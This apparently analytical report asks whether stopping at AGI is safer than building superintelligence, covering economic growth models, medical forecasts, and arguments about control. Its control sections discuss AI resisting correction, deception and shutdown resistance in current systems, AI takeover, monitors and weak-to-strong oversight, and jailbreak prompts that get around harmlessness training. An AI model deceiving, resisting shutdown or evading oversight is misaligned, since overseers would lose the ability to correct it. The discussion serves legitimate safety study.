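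The 19 percent is probably too low, because the formula leaves displaced office workers idle. If they all took physical jobs, the number of physical workers would double and the same model would give a rise of about 48 percent, which is still modest for a technology that does all the world's cognitive work.

Weak links limit the gains from both AGI and superintelligence. With *σ* at 0.3, doubling the output of mental work raises total output by 14 percent, a tenfold increase raises it by 18.9 percent, and an infinite increase raises it by 19.0 percent. Many copies of an AGI could supply the tenfold increase, so in this model superintelligence adds almost nothing more unless it can also do, or eliminate, the tasks that AGI leaves to people.

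Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, calming a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sport. Rewiring needs a dexterous robot, which AGI engineers might be able to design, and greater intelligence might help somewhat with that. But professional sport needs human players because spectators want to watch people, and greater intelligence won't change that preference.

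Past productivity growth also came mostly from using machines for more tasks, and AGI is mainly an advance in the range of tasks a machine can do. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had improved as they actually did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The calculation relies on what they call a "heroic measurement", since they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year. With other values of *σ*, the lost growth ranges from 57 percent to more than all of it.

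They also simulate the future, with AI speeding up research as well as production. If machines improve as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy can have infinite income, so this is best read as the point where the model breaks down.)

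*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that even that is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. The advances of 2026 make it unwise to assume that automation will keep to its historical pace. But faster progress in software and mathematics is weak evidence of how soon machines will do physical work such as rewiring houses.

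### What economists have measured so far

The measured effects on output are small, and they come mostly from building AI rather than using it. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* cites reports that investment in AI infrastructure accounted for half of American growth in the first half of 2025. That probably overstates its contribution, because imported chips don't add to a country's output. Spending on data centres also reflects what investors expect from AI and doesn't measure what AI produces.

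Forecasts of the productivity gains vary a lot. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoğlu's 2024 estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoğlu's choices and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, the first adds up to less than 1 percent and the second to about 7 percent.

None of this is good evidence about AGI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that companies adopted language models too recently for any lasting effect to show up in the statistics yet, and the effects of earlier technologies took years or decades to show up. The models have also improved a lot since Acemoğlu wrote. Both sides should expect small effects today, whether AGI turns out to be transformative or merely useful.

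Economic output may also be the wrong thing to measure. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than any effect on growth. A one-dollar pill that added ten healthy years to everyone's life would barely show up in national accounts.

### Amodei's five limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, tried to work out how far AI could speed up medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows a method from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help once it has run out of planes. Amodei asks in the same way what intelligence needs alongside it, and finds five things that could hold it back:

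- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead. If small errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only 20 days.
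- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow down or block technologies that work, as happened with nuclear power.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits over longer periods. It might develop laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, or help improve the clinical trial system. He therefore rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

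Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of all progress in the field comes from major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, that are made perhaps once a year. A very small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, most of whom could work in parallel.

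He is sceptical that AI could make a century of progress in biology in one year, since too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt. But he is open to the idea that it could make a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. He expects AI to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut deaths from cancer by 95 percent or more, prevent Alzheimer's, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

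Some of these forecasts extend existing trends and others go beyond them. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for several decades. At that pace, an 87 percent cut would take a century and a 95 percent cut almost 150 years. The lifespan forecast is shakier. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mainly because fewer children died, and Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing needs different methods.

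Amodei describes an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Each copy would be well above AGI as defined here and close to Aguirre's full AGI, but not clearly superintelligent.

The difference between full AGI and the modest kind matters because of Amodei's argument. If a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, a million copies of an average biologist might analyse a lot of data without inventing the next CRISPR. But a discovery that anyone could have made 25 years earlier may only need enough competent readers to notice it. Amodei's examples support both possibilities, so his forecast is good evidence of what full AGI could do but much weaker evidence of what the modest kind could do.

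One reader on LessWrong, in the thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that Amodei gives no reason why AI would stay only slightly better than the best humans for five to ten years. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that powerful AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If he is right, most of the medical benefit will arrive before superintelligence. He also writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this same level of AI raises "civilizational concerns" for him, so AI capable of the benefits he describes would also carry serious risks.

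### A drug that takes twelve years

To compare what AGI and superintelligence could achieve, suppose a new drug needs 4 years of research and 8 years of clinical trials.

| | Research | Trials | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Research 10 times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years |
| Research 1,000 times faster | 1.5 days | 8 years | about 8 years |
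| Research 10 times faster, trials halved | 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years |
| Research 1,000 times faster, trials halved | 1.5 days | 4 years | about 4 years |

If AGI speeds up research tenfold and superintelligence a thousandfold, superintelligence saves only about five months more than AGI. If superintelligence could also halve the length of trials and AGI could not, it would save 4.4 years more. If both could halve it, the difference would again be about five months. The advantage of superintelligence therefore depends mostly on whether trials can get shorter, and on how much intelligence that takes.

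Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need many patients to tell such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well can be tested on 100 patients instead of 900. Better drugs also qualify for faster approval. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough.

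The vaccines are an unusually favourable case. Governments paid for much of the work in advance, and the disease was so common that trials quickly recorded enough infections to show whether the vaccines worked. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's might take ten years, however well the drug worked, because enough untreated people would have to fall ill for comparison. Ageing is harder still, and Amodei says progress may depend on finding reliable biomarkers, measurements that show within months whether a treatment is slowing it.

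Simulations could shorten trials further, but Russell explains in *Human Compatible* why they are difficult. A scientist can test whether a drug cures cancer in an animal by injecting the animal and waiting several weeks. An accurate simulation could replace that test, but it would require knowledge of biology that nobody has yet, so more experiments have to come first. Russell expects machines to run huge numbers of these experiments in parallel and combine the results. He also thinks a useful simulation needn't track every molecule, because living things regulate themselves and small initial differences usually don't lead to large ones later.

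Before regulators could trust even a perfect simulation, someone would have to compare its predictions with what happens to real patients. The records of old trials contain only part of the evidence needed. A superintelligence might build a better simulation than AGI could, but it would have to wait just as long for new results.

Choosing the right drug may matter more than testing it quickly. The twelve-year example assumes that the first candidate works. If only one candidate in five succeeds and a company tries them one after another, it will need five attempts on average, which would take 60 years without AI and 42 years if AI made research ten times faster. If AI also raised the success rate to one in two, the average would fall to about 17 years without any change to the trials. With a lot of money and many willing patients, but no extra intelligence, a company could also test five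 candidates at once. At the original success rate, this would give it a 67 percent chance of finding a working drug in 8.4 years.

AGI is most likely to fall short in medicine. Thousands of processes interact in an ageing body, more than any specialist could learn in a lifetime, and a system might need to understand them all together to keep a very old person alive. Many fast copies of an AGI could divide up the reading, but it may be harder to split up the work of understanding how the processes interact.

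The answer also depends on how much people want from medicine. A lifespan of 150 would leave the average person about 115 more years, three times what they can expect now but only 8 percent of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model. AGI might be able to cure most diseases even if it can't extend life to a thousand years. Amodei suggests that the first could lead to the second, because people who live to 150 might still be alive when later treatments arrive, though he adds that nobody can guarantee this is biologically possible.

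### Science outside medicine

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts a century of technological progress across all of science in less than a decade. Its argument starts from the point when AI does as much research as all human scientists combined. The computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency improvements let each chip do about ten times as much work each year. Together these would increase AI's research effort 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by about 4 percent. Two years after AI matched human scientists, it would be doing almost 580 times as much research as they do.

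The process starts with AI that can replace human researchers, so AGI is enough to begin it. But it depends on trends from before 2025 continuing for several years after AI reaches that level. The paper also expects much slower progress in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development. Hundreds of times more research effort would not produce hundreds of times more discoveries if researchers all had to wait to use the same accelerator.

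Superintelligence should have its largest advantage in subjects that need little except thought, such as mathematics, where AI has already solved famous problems. Some advances in these subjects have obvious uses, such as better algorithms or computer simulations of new materials. But when people say what they want from AI, they mostly mention other subjects. Someone who mainly hopes to understand the universe has more reason to want superintelligence than someone who hopes to see a parent recover from cancer.

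### Climate and poverty

Better technology can make it easier to agree on action against climate change. Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal, and lab-grown meat, so that many objections to acting would no longer hold. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air costs $500. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so removing it all would cost $20 trillion, more than a quarter of the $76 trillion that Russell started from. If researchers cut the price to $50, it would cost less than 3 percent. In Russell's richer world of $750 trillion, even the $500 price would take about the same share of income, unless people used their new wealth to emit far more.

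AGI could plausibly help with the price and the income, since neither obviously requires an idea that humans couldn't come up with. Someone would still have to pay for carbon removal, and every country would prefer that the others did. Clean power that is cheaper than coal avoids this problem, so it is a much more promising target for research.

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease. Output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, and he thinks governments advised by AI might match or beat that. In what he calls a "dream scenario", new technologies would add another 10 percent a year, and sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's current income in 5 to 10 years. The lower end of that range is too optimistic. Growth of 20 percent a year would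 turn $2,000 into $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is roughly China's level, and population growth would slow the rise in income per person.

Advice only helps a government that wants to follow it. Officials who profit from a bad policy can see what is wrong with it without a superintelligence's help. Amodei points out that corruption and poverty reinforce each other, and he doesn't think governments should hand their economic policy over to AI.

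He is more hopeful about health, and expects perhaps half of AI's medical benefits to reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Some health measures need very little cooperation. A single-dose malaria vaccine is far easier to distribute than a drug that patients take every time they fall ill, and releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the disease requires only one or a few central decisions. Both are the sort of thing that good biologists invent, so AGI could get around the coordination problem here as well as a superintelligence could.

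### Goals that depend on agreement

Amodei expects AI to improve health, but he finds no strong reason to think it will advance peace and democracy in the same way. Both sides in a conflict can use AI, whereas a disease can't use it to resist treatment. AI could help dissidents organise, but it could also give a dictator better surveillance and propaganda. If two rival countries have equally good AGI, neither gains an advantage from it, and the same is true if both have equally good superintelligence.

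AGI could mediate disputes, as Aguirre hopes AI tools will, and check that each side keeps its promises. A smarter mediator may make little difference when a deal fails because the parties want incompatible things.

Some goals are impossible for everyone to achieve at once. Russell notes that land is finite, so not everyone can have a mansion in a private park, and that only 1 percent of people can be in the top 1 percent of anything. No AI could change these limits, although AI could make the other 99 percent much more comfortable.

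Military superiority is also relative. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, and use it to achieve military superiority. AGI is enough for that only while rivals have weaker AI. Once they catch up, a government that wants to stay ahead has a reason to build superintelligence, even if AGI has already given its citizens most of what they wanted.

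## Whether superintelligence is harder to control than AGI

The case for stopping at AGI requires superintelligence to be much harder to control than AGI. An argument that nobody could control a superintelligence doesn't support this case if it also applies to AGI, because it would then count against building either. Most well-known arguments about control are about superintelligence, and few writers check whether those arguments also apply to AGI.

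### "Control Inversion"

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that companies are on course to build superintelligence that people fundamentally could not control. "Meaningful human control", in Aguirre's definition, means that people can do five things:

- understand what the system is doing
- change its goals
- set boundaries on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

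Control is separate from alignment. A perfectly aligned superintelligence that nobody could switch off would be out of control by this definition, even if everyone was happy with it. People who do control a system may still use it badly.

Aguirre's test sets a high standard. Employers can override an employee's decisions, but they can't rewrite the employee's goals, and they know the employee's reasoning only from the employee's words and actions. An AGI could therefore fail the test and still be about as manageable as a human workforce.

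Aguirre's first argument is that control is adversarial. An AI whose goals conflict with its supervisors' has a reason to resist correction, and a superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy than the people trying to correct it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, which do terrible damage but involve no adversary trying to stop the cleanup.

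As evidence, Aguirre cites deception and resistance to shutdown in present-day AI systems. Those systems are not superintelligent, so the conflict could begin with AGI or earlier, though superintelligence would change who is likely to win.

Chess ratings show how much a difference in skill can matter. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent, and one rated 800 points above should score 99 percent. But a decent club player who starts with an extra queen will usually beat a grandmaster. People would start with a big advantage over any AI, because they own the chips and the power supply. Aguirre thinks they would lose "regardless of initial constraints". This is the least certain step in the argument. *Superintelligence 8*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection that a large gain in intelligence need not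 bring a comparable gain in power.

Davis is probably right about a superintelligence that has no connection to the outside world. But its owners would get almost nothing from it, and every permission they granted to make it more useful would reduce their advantage.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's second argument applies even if the AI is perfectly aligned. It compares human overseers to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a fast-growing company. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that weeks of work go by whenever the chief executive sleeps. Well-meaning employees find ways around someone so slow and so rarely available, until the company more or less runs itself and the chief executive is no longer in charge, even though nobody has rebelled.

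A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person can do 800 hours of work, or 20 working weeks, in an eight-hour day. Suppose it must ask for approval after each week's work, which takes it 24 minutes, and its supervisor needs an hour to decide. The system will spend 71 percent of its time waiting, and a competitor that drops the approvals will get 3.5 times as much work out of the same system. At ten times human speed, the system would wait only 20 percent of the time, and the competitor would get only 25 percent more work by dropping the approvals.

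The speed argument does not depend on how clever the system is. The human-level geniuses that Amodei expects could be just as fast as a superintelligence. Sandberg (2018) notes that machinery responds slowly however fast the computer is, and lists loss of control among the risks of faster computation in general. The argument therefore gives no reason to stop at AGI rather than before it. Developers could also slow down either kind of AI if they were willing to accept less output.

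Slowing an AI down doesn't help if people can't follow its thinking at any speed. Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a newborn AGI, loyal to a creator who is a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and the AGI can ask it one question a week. The AGI will make most decisions itself, and giving the fern more time wouldn't change that. Aguirre applies the analogy to a fully fledged AGI, but it fits superintelligence better, because people can usually follow a top expert's explanation if they have enough time, and many of them could have become experts themselves.

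Aguirre's third argument concerns the conditions under which companies are developing AI. Competition and the savings from delegating work weaken control, and autonomous systems might spread beyond their owners' reach. These pressures would affect AGI at least as much, since companies would deploy it first. *Keep the Future Human* warns that people may stop understanding important systems as they come to rely on AI they can't fully comprehend. A hospital that no longer trained doctors to question an AI's diagnoses would lose control of that AI even if no one had built a smarter one.

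Aguirre does allow that controlling a superintelligence might be possible in theory. Developers would have to use formally verified systems, whose properties are mathematically proven, and extend their abilities gradually. They would have to reverse current priorities almost completely.

### One critical try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment must work the first time a failure would be fatal. They expect it to fail because developers train an AI to behave in certain ways but can't choose the goals it ends up with. Max Harms, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this with evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced people who use birth control.

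In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't claiming any of the difficulties of alignment would defeat human science if it had 100 years and unlimited retries. Retries can greatly raise the chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, one attempt will probably fail, but 22 attempts have a 90 percent chance of producing at least one success.

A mistake in aligning a superintelligence could disable the means of fixing it. The essay *Irretrievability* uses the story of Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s, to answer the common reply that developers could correct a superintelligence after launching it. The probe's engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no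 longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk, objects that people will have more than one try if AI improves continuously, even if it improves fairly fast. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes and disputes this objection. A comment under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even if progress is smooth, people will at some point move from being able to learn from their failures to a situation where "failure kills the observer", and what they learned before will have to carry over. *Irretrievability* points out that the German army of 1940 came through the Ardennes one battalion after another, but France still had no time to rebuild its defences.

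Gradual progress should still help, because each system then resembles the last one more closely. Suppose safety depends on 20 properties of a system, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of carrying over to the first dangerous system. The chance that all 20 carry over is only 36 percent. If smaller steps raise each chance to 99.5 percent, the chance that all 20 carry over rises to 90 percent. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's case, thinks three years of work with near-human AGI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. This is a guess, but the disagreement depends on estimates of this kind.

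In her review, *More Was Possible*, Collier also argues that slightly different stories about AI takeover call for substantially different research and policies. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, complain that the book contains no theory that data could falsify. Lawfare lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions the book leaves open. These criticisms are fair, but a prediction about what happens after the last safe experiment is bound to be hard to test, and that difficulty is no reason to feel safer.

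The argument does separate AGI from superintelligence to some extent. Carlsmith's later essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), focuses on the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Before that point, people can survive a failure and learn from it. A modest AGI would fall short of that point, but a superintelligence might well reach it. However, reaching it depends on the combined power of all the AI systems, so many fast copies of an AGI could also do so.

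### Instructions from ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer sets aside the possibility that a superintelligence would refuse to obey. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he argues that even a willing one would be difficult to instruct sensibly, because it would have options that people could not have dreamed of. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow managed to align humans with their interests:

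| What the humans are willing or allowed to do | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Help with familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and an epidemic destroys the colonies |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Give the ants information, but not act | They can't explain infectious disease to an ant |
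| Take only actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not develop an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hills unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants, who never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans guesses, and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light |

None of these humans is hostile to ants. In most of the stories, the humans are either too restricted to help much or free to do things the ants never had a chance to approve.

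This argument separates the two kinds of AI better than any of Aguirre's or Yudkowsky's. An AGI's plans would consist of ideas that people could have had, so a capable person could understand them with enough time. But Conitzer assumes an enormous gap between superintelligence and people. A system could be much smarter than the best human brains, and so satisfy Bostrom's definition, without being as far above people as people are above ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that people will always be able to contribute usefully, but sees little reason for confidence in it. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can comprehend.

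People also have an advantage over the ants, because they can ask a superintelligence to explain itself and to propose only plans they can follow. They would then have to give up the plans they can't follow, as with the antifungal. Those would include many of the things a superintelligence could do and an AGI couldn't, so this kind of control would remove much of the reason to build a superintelligence. The exceptions are results that people can judge without understanding how the AI reached them.

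### Checking the results

Mathematics is the best example of such a case. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof mechanically, so it doesn't matter how much more capable the author is than the reader. AI produced the 2026 proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and VP ≠ VNP, and computers checked them. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

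Medicine is a weaker example. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows how it works. But if 3,000 patients take the drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million would take 3 million patients. Most drugs are worth using without that much evidence, but an AI system that might cause a catastrophe may not be.

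Tests also have to resemble the conditions of use. NASA lost contact with another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. According to *Irretrievability*, the most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth, such as those in vacuum chambers, would not have reproduced those months of weightlessness.

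An AI's advice is hardest to check when it concerns a whole society. A plan to reorganise a country's economy might take ten years to show results, and nobody can run the same country without the plan for comparison. A superintelligence's advice might be much better than an AGI's, but people would be less likely to find the flaw in a bad plan before adopting it.

### What the undecidability proof covers

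Instead of checking an AI's work, people could try to check the AI itself. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no general method can do this.

Suppose someone had a program, call it Harm, that could determine whether running any given program on any given input would hurt people. For any ordinary program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when *T* finishes, so Harm could be used to determine whether any program finishes on a given input. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that in every case (the halting problem is undecidable), so Harm can't exist.

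To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. A laptop with enough memory could do that too. They quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". The proof therefore covers AGI, smartphones and people with pencil and paper as much as superintelligence. Alfonseca told Synced (*Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?*, 2021) that nobody could fully control AGI either, and that people could control a superintelligence in some cases but not all.

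The proof is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that developers don't need to check arbitrary programs, only the particular ones they want to run. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. The researchers add that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs and is easier to analyse.

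The theorem rules out a checker that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A checker could also avoid this limit by allowing only programs it can prove safe, though it would then reject some harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues respond to the point about particular programs by arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence built to tackle poverty or epidemics would take in information about the whole world, and they don't think such a system could be formally verified. This is a serious practical difficulty, but an AGI doing the same job would take in much of the same information.

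They also compare the task to finding the "busy beaver", the simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. This problem is undecidable in general, and in 2021 nobody had solved it for Turing machines with five states. An online collaboration did so in 2024, with a computer-checked proof. Particular cases of an undecidable problem can therefore still be solved, though each additional state makes this one much harder. Larger AI systems may likewise be harder to verify, but an AGI and a superintelligence could be the same size.

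### AGI as a supervisor

Another reply is that people could supervise a superintelligence indirectly. They could use an AGI they trusted to help align a slightly more capable system, use that one to align the next, and so on. If each step has an independent 95 percent chance of working, the chance that ten steps in a row all work is about 60 percent. If each step has a 99 percent chance, it is about 90 percent.

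An AGI might have its own reasons to want this problem solved. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans showed that an AI that switches on a more powerful one may face the same control problem as people do, because the new AI could take its resources. Under Gans's assumptions, the first AI would choose not to switch the new one on. That would help people only if the AGI's goals were already acceptable.

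Conitzer doubts that an AGI would understand a superintelligence's perspective much better than people do, although he thinks it could help somewhat. *Irretrievability* mocks the idea of seeking such help by imagining a French plan to kidnap a German infant, raise him, and have him reveal how to defeat Germany once he is old enough to know but still too young to think of lying.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested part of the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They couldn't study people supervising a superhuman AI, so they used a small model to supervise a large one. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, though its labels were often wrong. They trained GPT-4 on those labels and compared it with a copy of GPT-4 trained on correct answers.

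They measured how much of the gap between the small model and the correctly trained GPT-4 the student recovered. If the small model scores 60 percent, the correctly trained GPT-4 scores 90 percent, and the student scores 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks, weakest supervisor and strongest student | about 25%, or nearly 80% with a method that encourages the student to trust its own answers |
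| Chess puzzles | close to zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in ability |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | usually about 10% |

The students did better than their supervisors, which is encouraging, but the effect of a wider capability gap depended on the task. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language tasks and less of it in chess.

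Burns and colleagues pointed out two important differences between their experiments and the real problem. GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about similar tasks, so the labels may mainly have brought out what it had already learned. No such writing exists about ideas that no human has had. A future model might also imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

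*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) later gave a theoretical explanation for part of the result. It showed that, under certain conditions, a student's improvement over its teacher depends on how much it disagrees with the teacher's labels, so a student that copied its teacher perfectly would gain nothing.

Other researchers had AI systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. Debates raised their accuracy from 60 percent without help to 88 percent. But these judges lacked information rather than ability. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried tasks without this information gap, and debate had mixed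 benefits over letting the judge answer alone. The second result is more relevant to superintelligence, because its supervisors would lack ability.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* that oversight generally succeeds less often as the capability gap grows. This is the most direct evidence for premise 3, though it comes from games and simulations with systems far below superintelligence.

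### Reading the models

An AI would be much easier to supervise if people could see what it was thinking. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the activity inside its neural network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached some of its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the model first identified the state as Texas and then the capital as Austin. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

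So developers did not fully have the first of Aguirre's five abilities, even with a model much weaker than those of late 2026. Putting an AI's thoughts into words also works best for thoughts that people could have had. Better tools might describe an AGI's plan faithfully but still fail to describe a superintelligence's plan in words anyone could understand.

How hard an AI is to control depends on when people build it as well as on how intelligent it is. Interpretability could improve faster than AI does, particularly if developers waited. A superintelligence built in 2045 whose developers could read its goals accurately might be easier to control than an AGI built in 2027 whose developers could not.

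### Whether people can control AGI

Yampolskiy (2022) points out that nobody has formally established that people can control AGI, let alone superintelligence, and argues that people can't fully control either one. Nobody has formally established that companies can control their employees either, but they mostly manage to through audits, divided responsibilities, and the threat of dismissal or prosecution. This works partly because no employee can outthink all the others, and because most frauds are small enough for the company to survive.

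Those two conditions could also hold for a modest AGI. But companies also rely on their employees being different people. If one employee in 100 would approve a fraudulent payment, and each payment needs two independent approvals, about one fraudulent payment in 10,000 will get through. Two copies of the same AGI are likely to have the same flaws, so using them as the two approvers could raise that rate to nearly one in 100. A company could avoid much of this problem by making one of the approvers a person or an AI with different training.

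A person checking an AI's work can be as capable as an AGI but not as capable as a superintelligence. This is the most solid difference between the two, and it makes premise 3 plausible for work whose results people can't easily test. But being able to check an AGI's work protects people only if somebody does the checking. An AGI that works at human speed around the clock does as much as 4.4 full-time employees. If checking its work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person can supervise two such systems. At 100 times human speed, a single system would need 44 people to check its work, and its owner could save a lot of money by laying off most of them.

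## Whether a controlled superintelligence would still be unwelcome

If developers solve the problem of control and a superintelligence does whatever its owners tell it to, everyone else still has to worry about how the owners will use it. Even if the owners mean well, people could gradually lose influence over companies and governments that no longer need their work, and many might struggle to see the point of their own efforts. These worries support stopping at AGI only if AGI would not cause the same harm.

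### Who gives the orders

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that making AI more obedient can make it more dangerous. They use "AGI" for AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people, which is close to this report's definition of superintelligence.

An aligned AI pursues the goals of some person or group, called the alignment target. The target could be a company, a government or the AI's users, and the definition doesn't require the AI to consider anyone else. If a misaligned AI could take over the world for its own purposes, an equally powerful aligned AI could do so for its owners. A misaligned AI would be much less useful to a would-be dictator, because it might abandon a long plan halfway through.

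Better alignment therefore makes an AI takeover less likely but makes AI easier for people to misuse. Suppose a misaligned superintelligence would cause a catastrophe 90 percent of the time, and the owners of an aligned one would do so 30 percent of the time. Raising the chance of successful alignment from 50 to 90 percent would cut the total risk from 60 to 36 percent, although the risk from misuse would grow from 15 to 27 percent. Alignment is well worth having in this example, but even perfect alignment would leave a 30 percent risk.

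Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see the same trade-off in methods that companies already use. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the first two qualities also help a user who is planning an attack. Harmlessness works against this, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of extra training can remove it. Anyone who can retrain a model, including someone who has stolen it, can give it different goals. The developers of constitutional AI, a method in which an AI supplies the feedback that people used to give, acknowledged that the method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

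They suggest some ways to reduce one risk without increasing the other. Developers could align the AI with everyone whose interests matter morally. They could also align it only partially, well enough that it never seizes power but not so well that it could reliably serve a tyrant. Partial alignment might leave both risks in place, though, since a single successful misuse of a very powerful AI could be catastrophic. Aligning AI with everyone is more appealing, but the people who build the AI would have to choose to share it, and they have the most to gain from keeping it to themselves.

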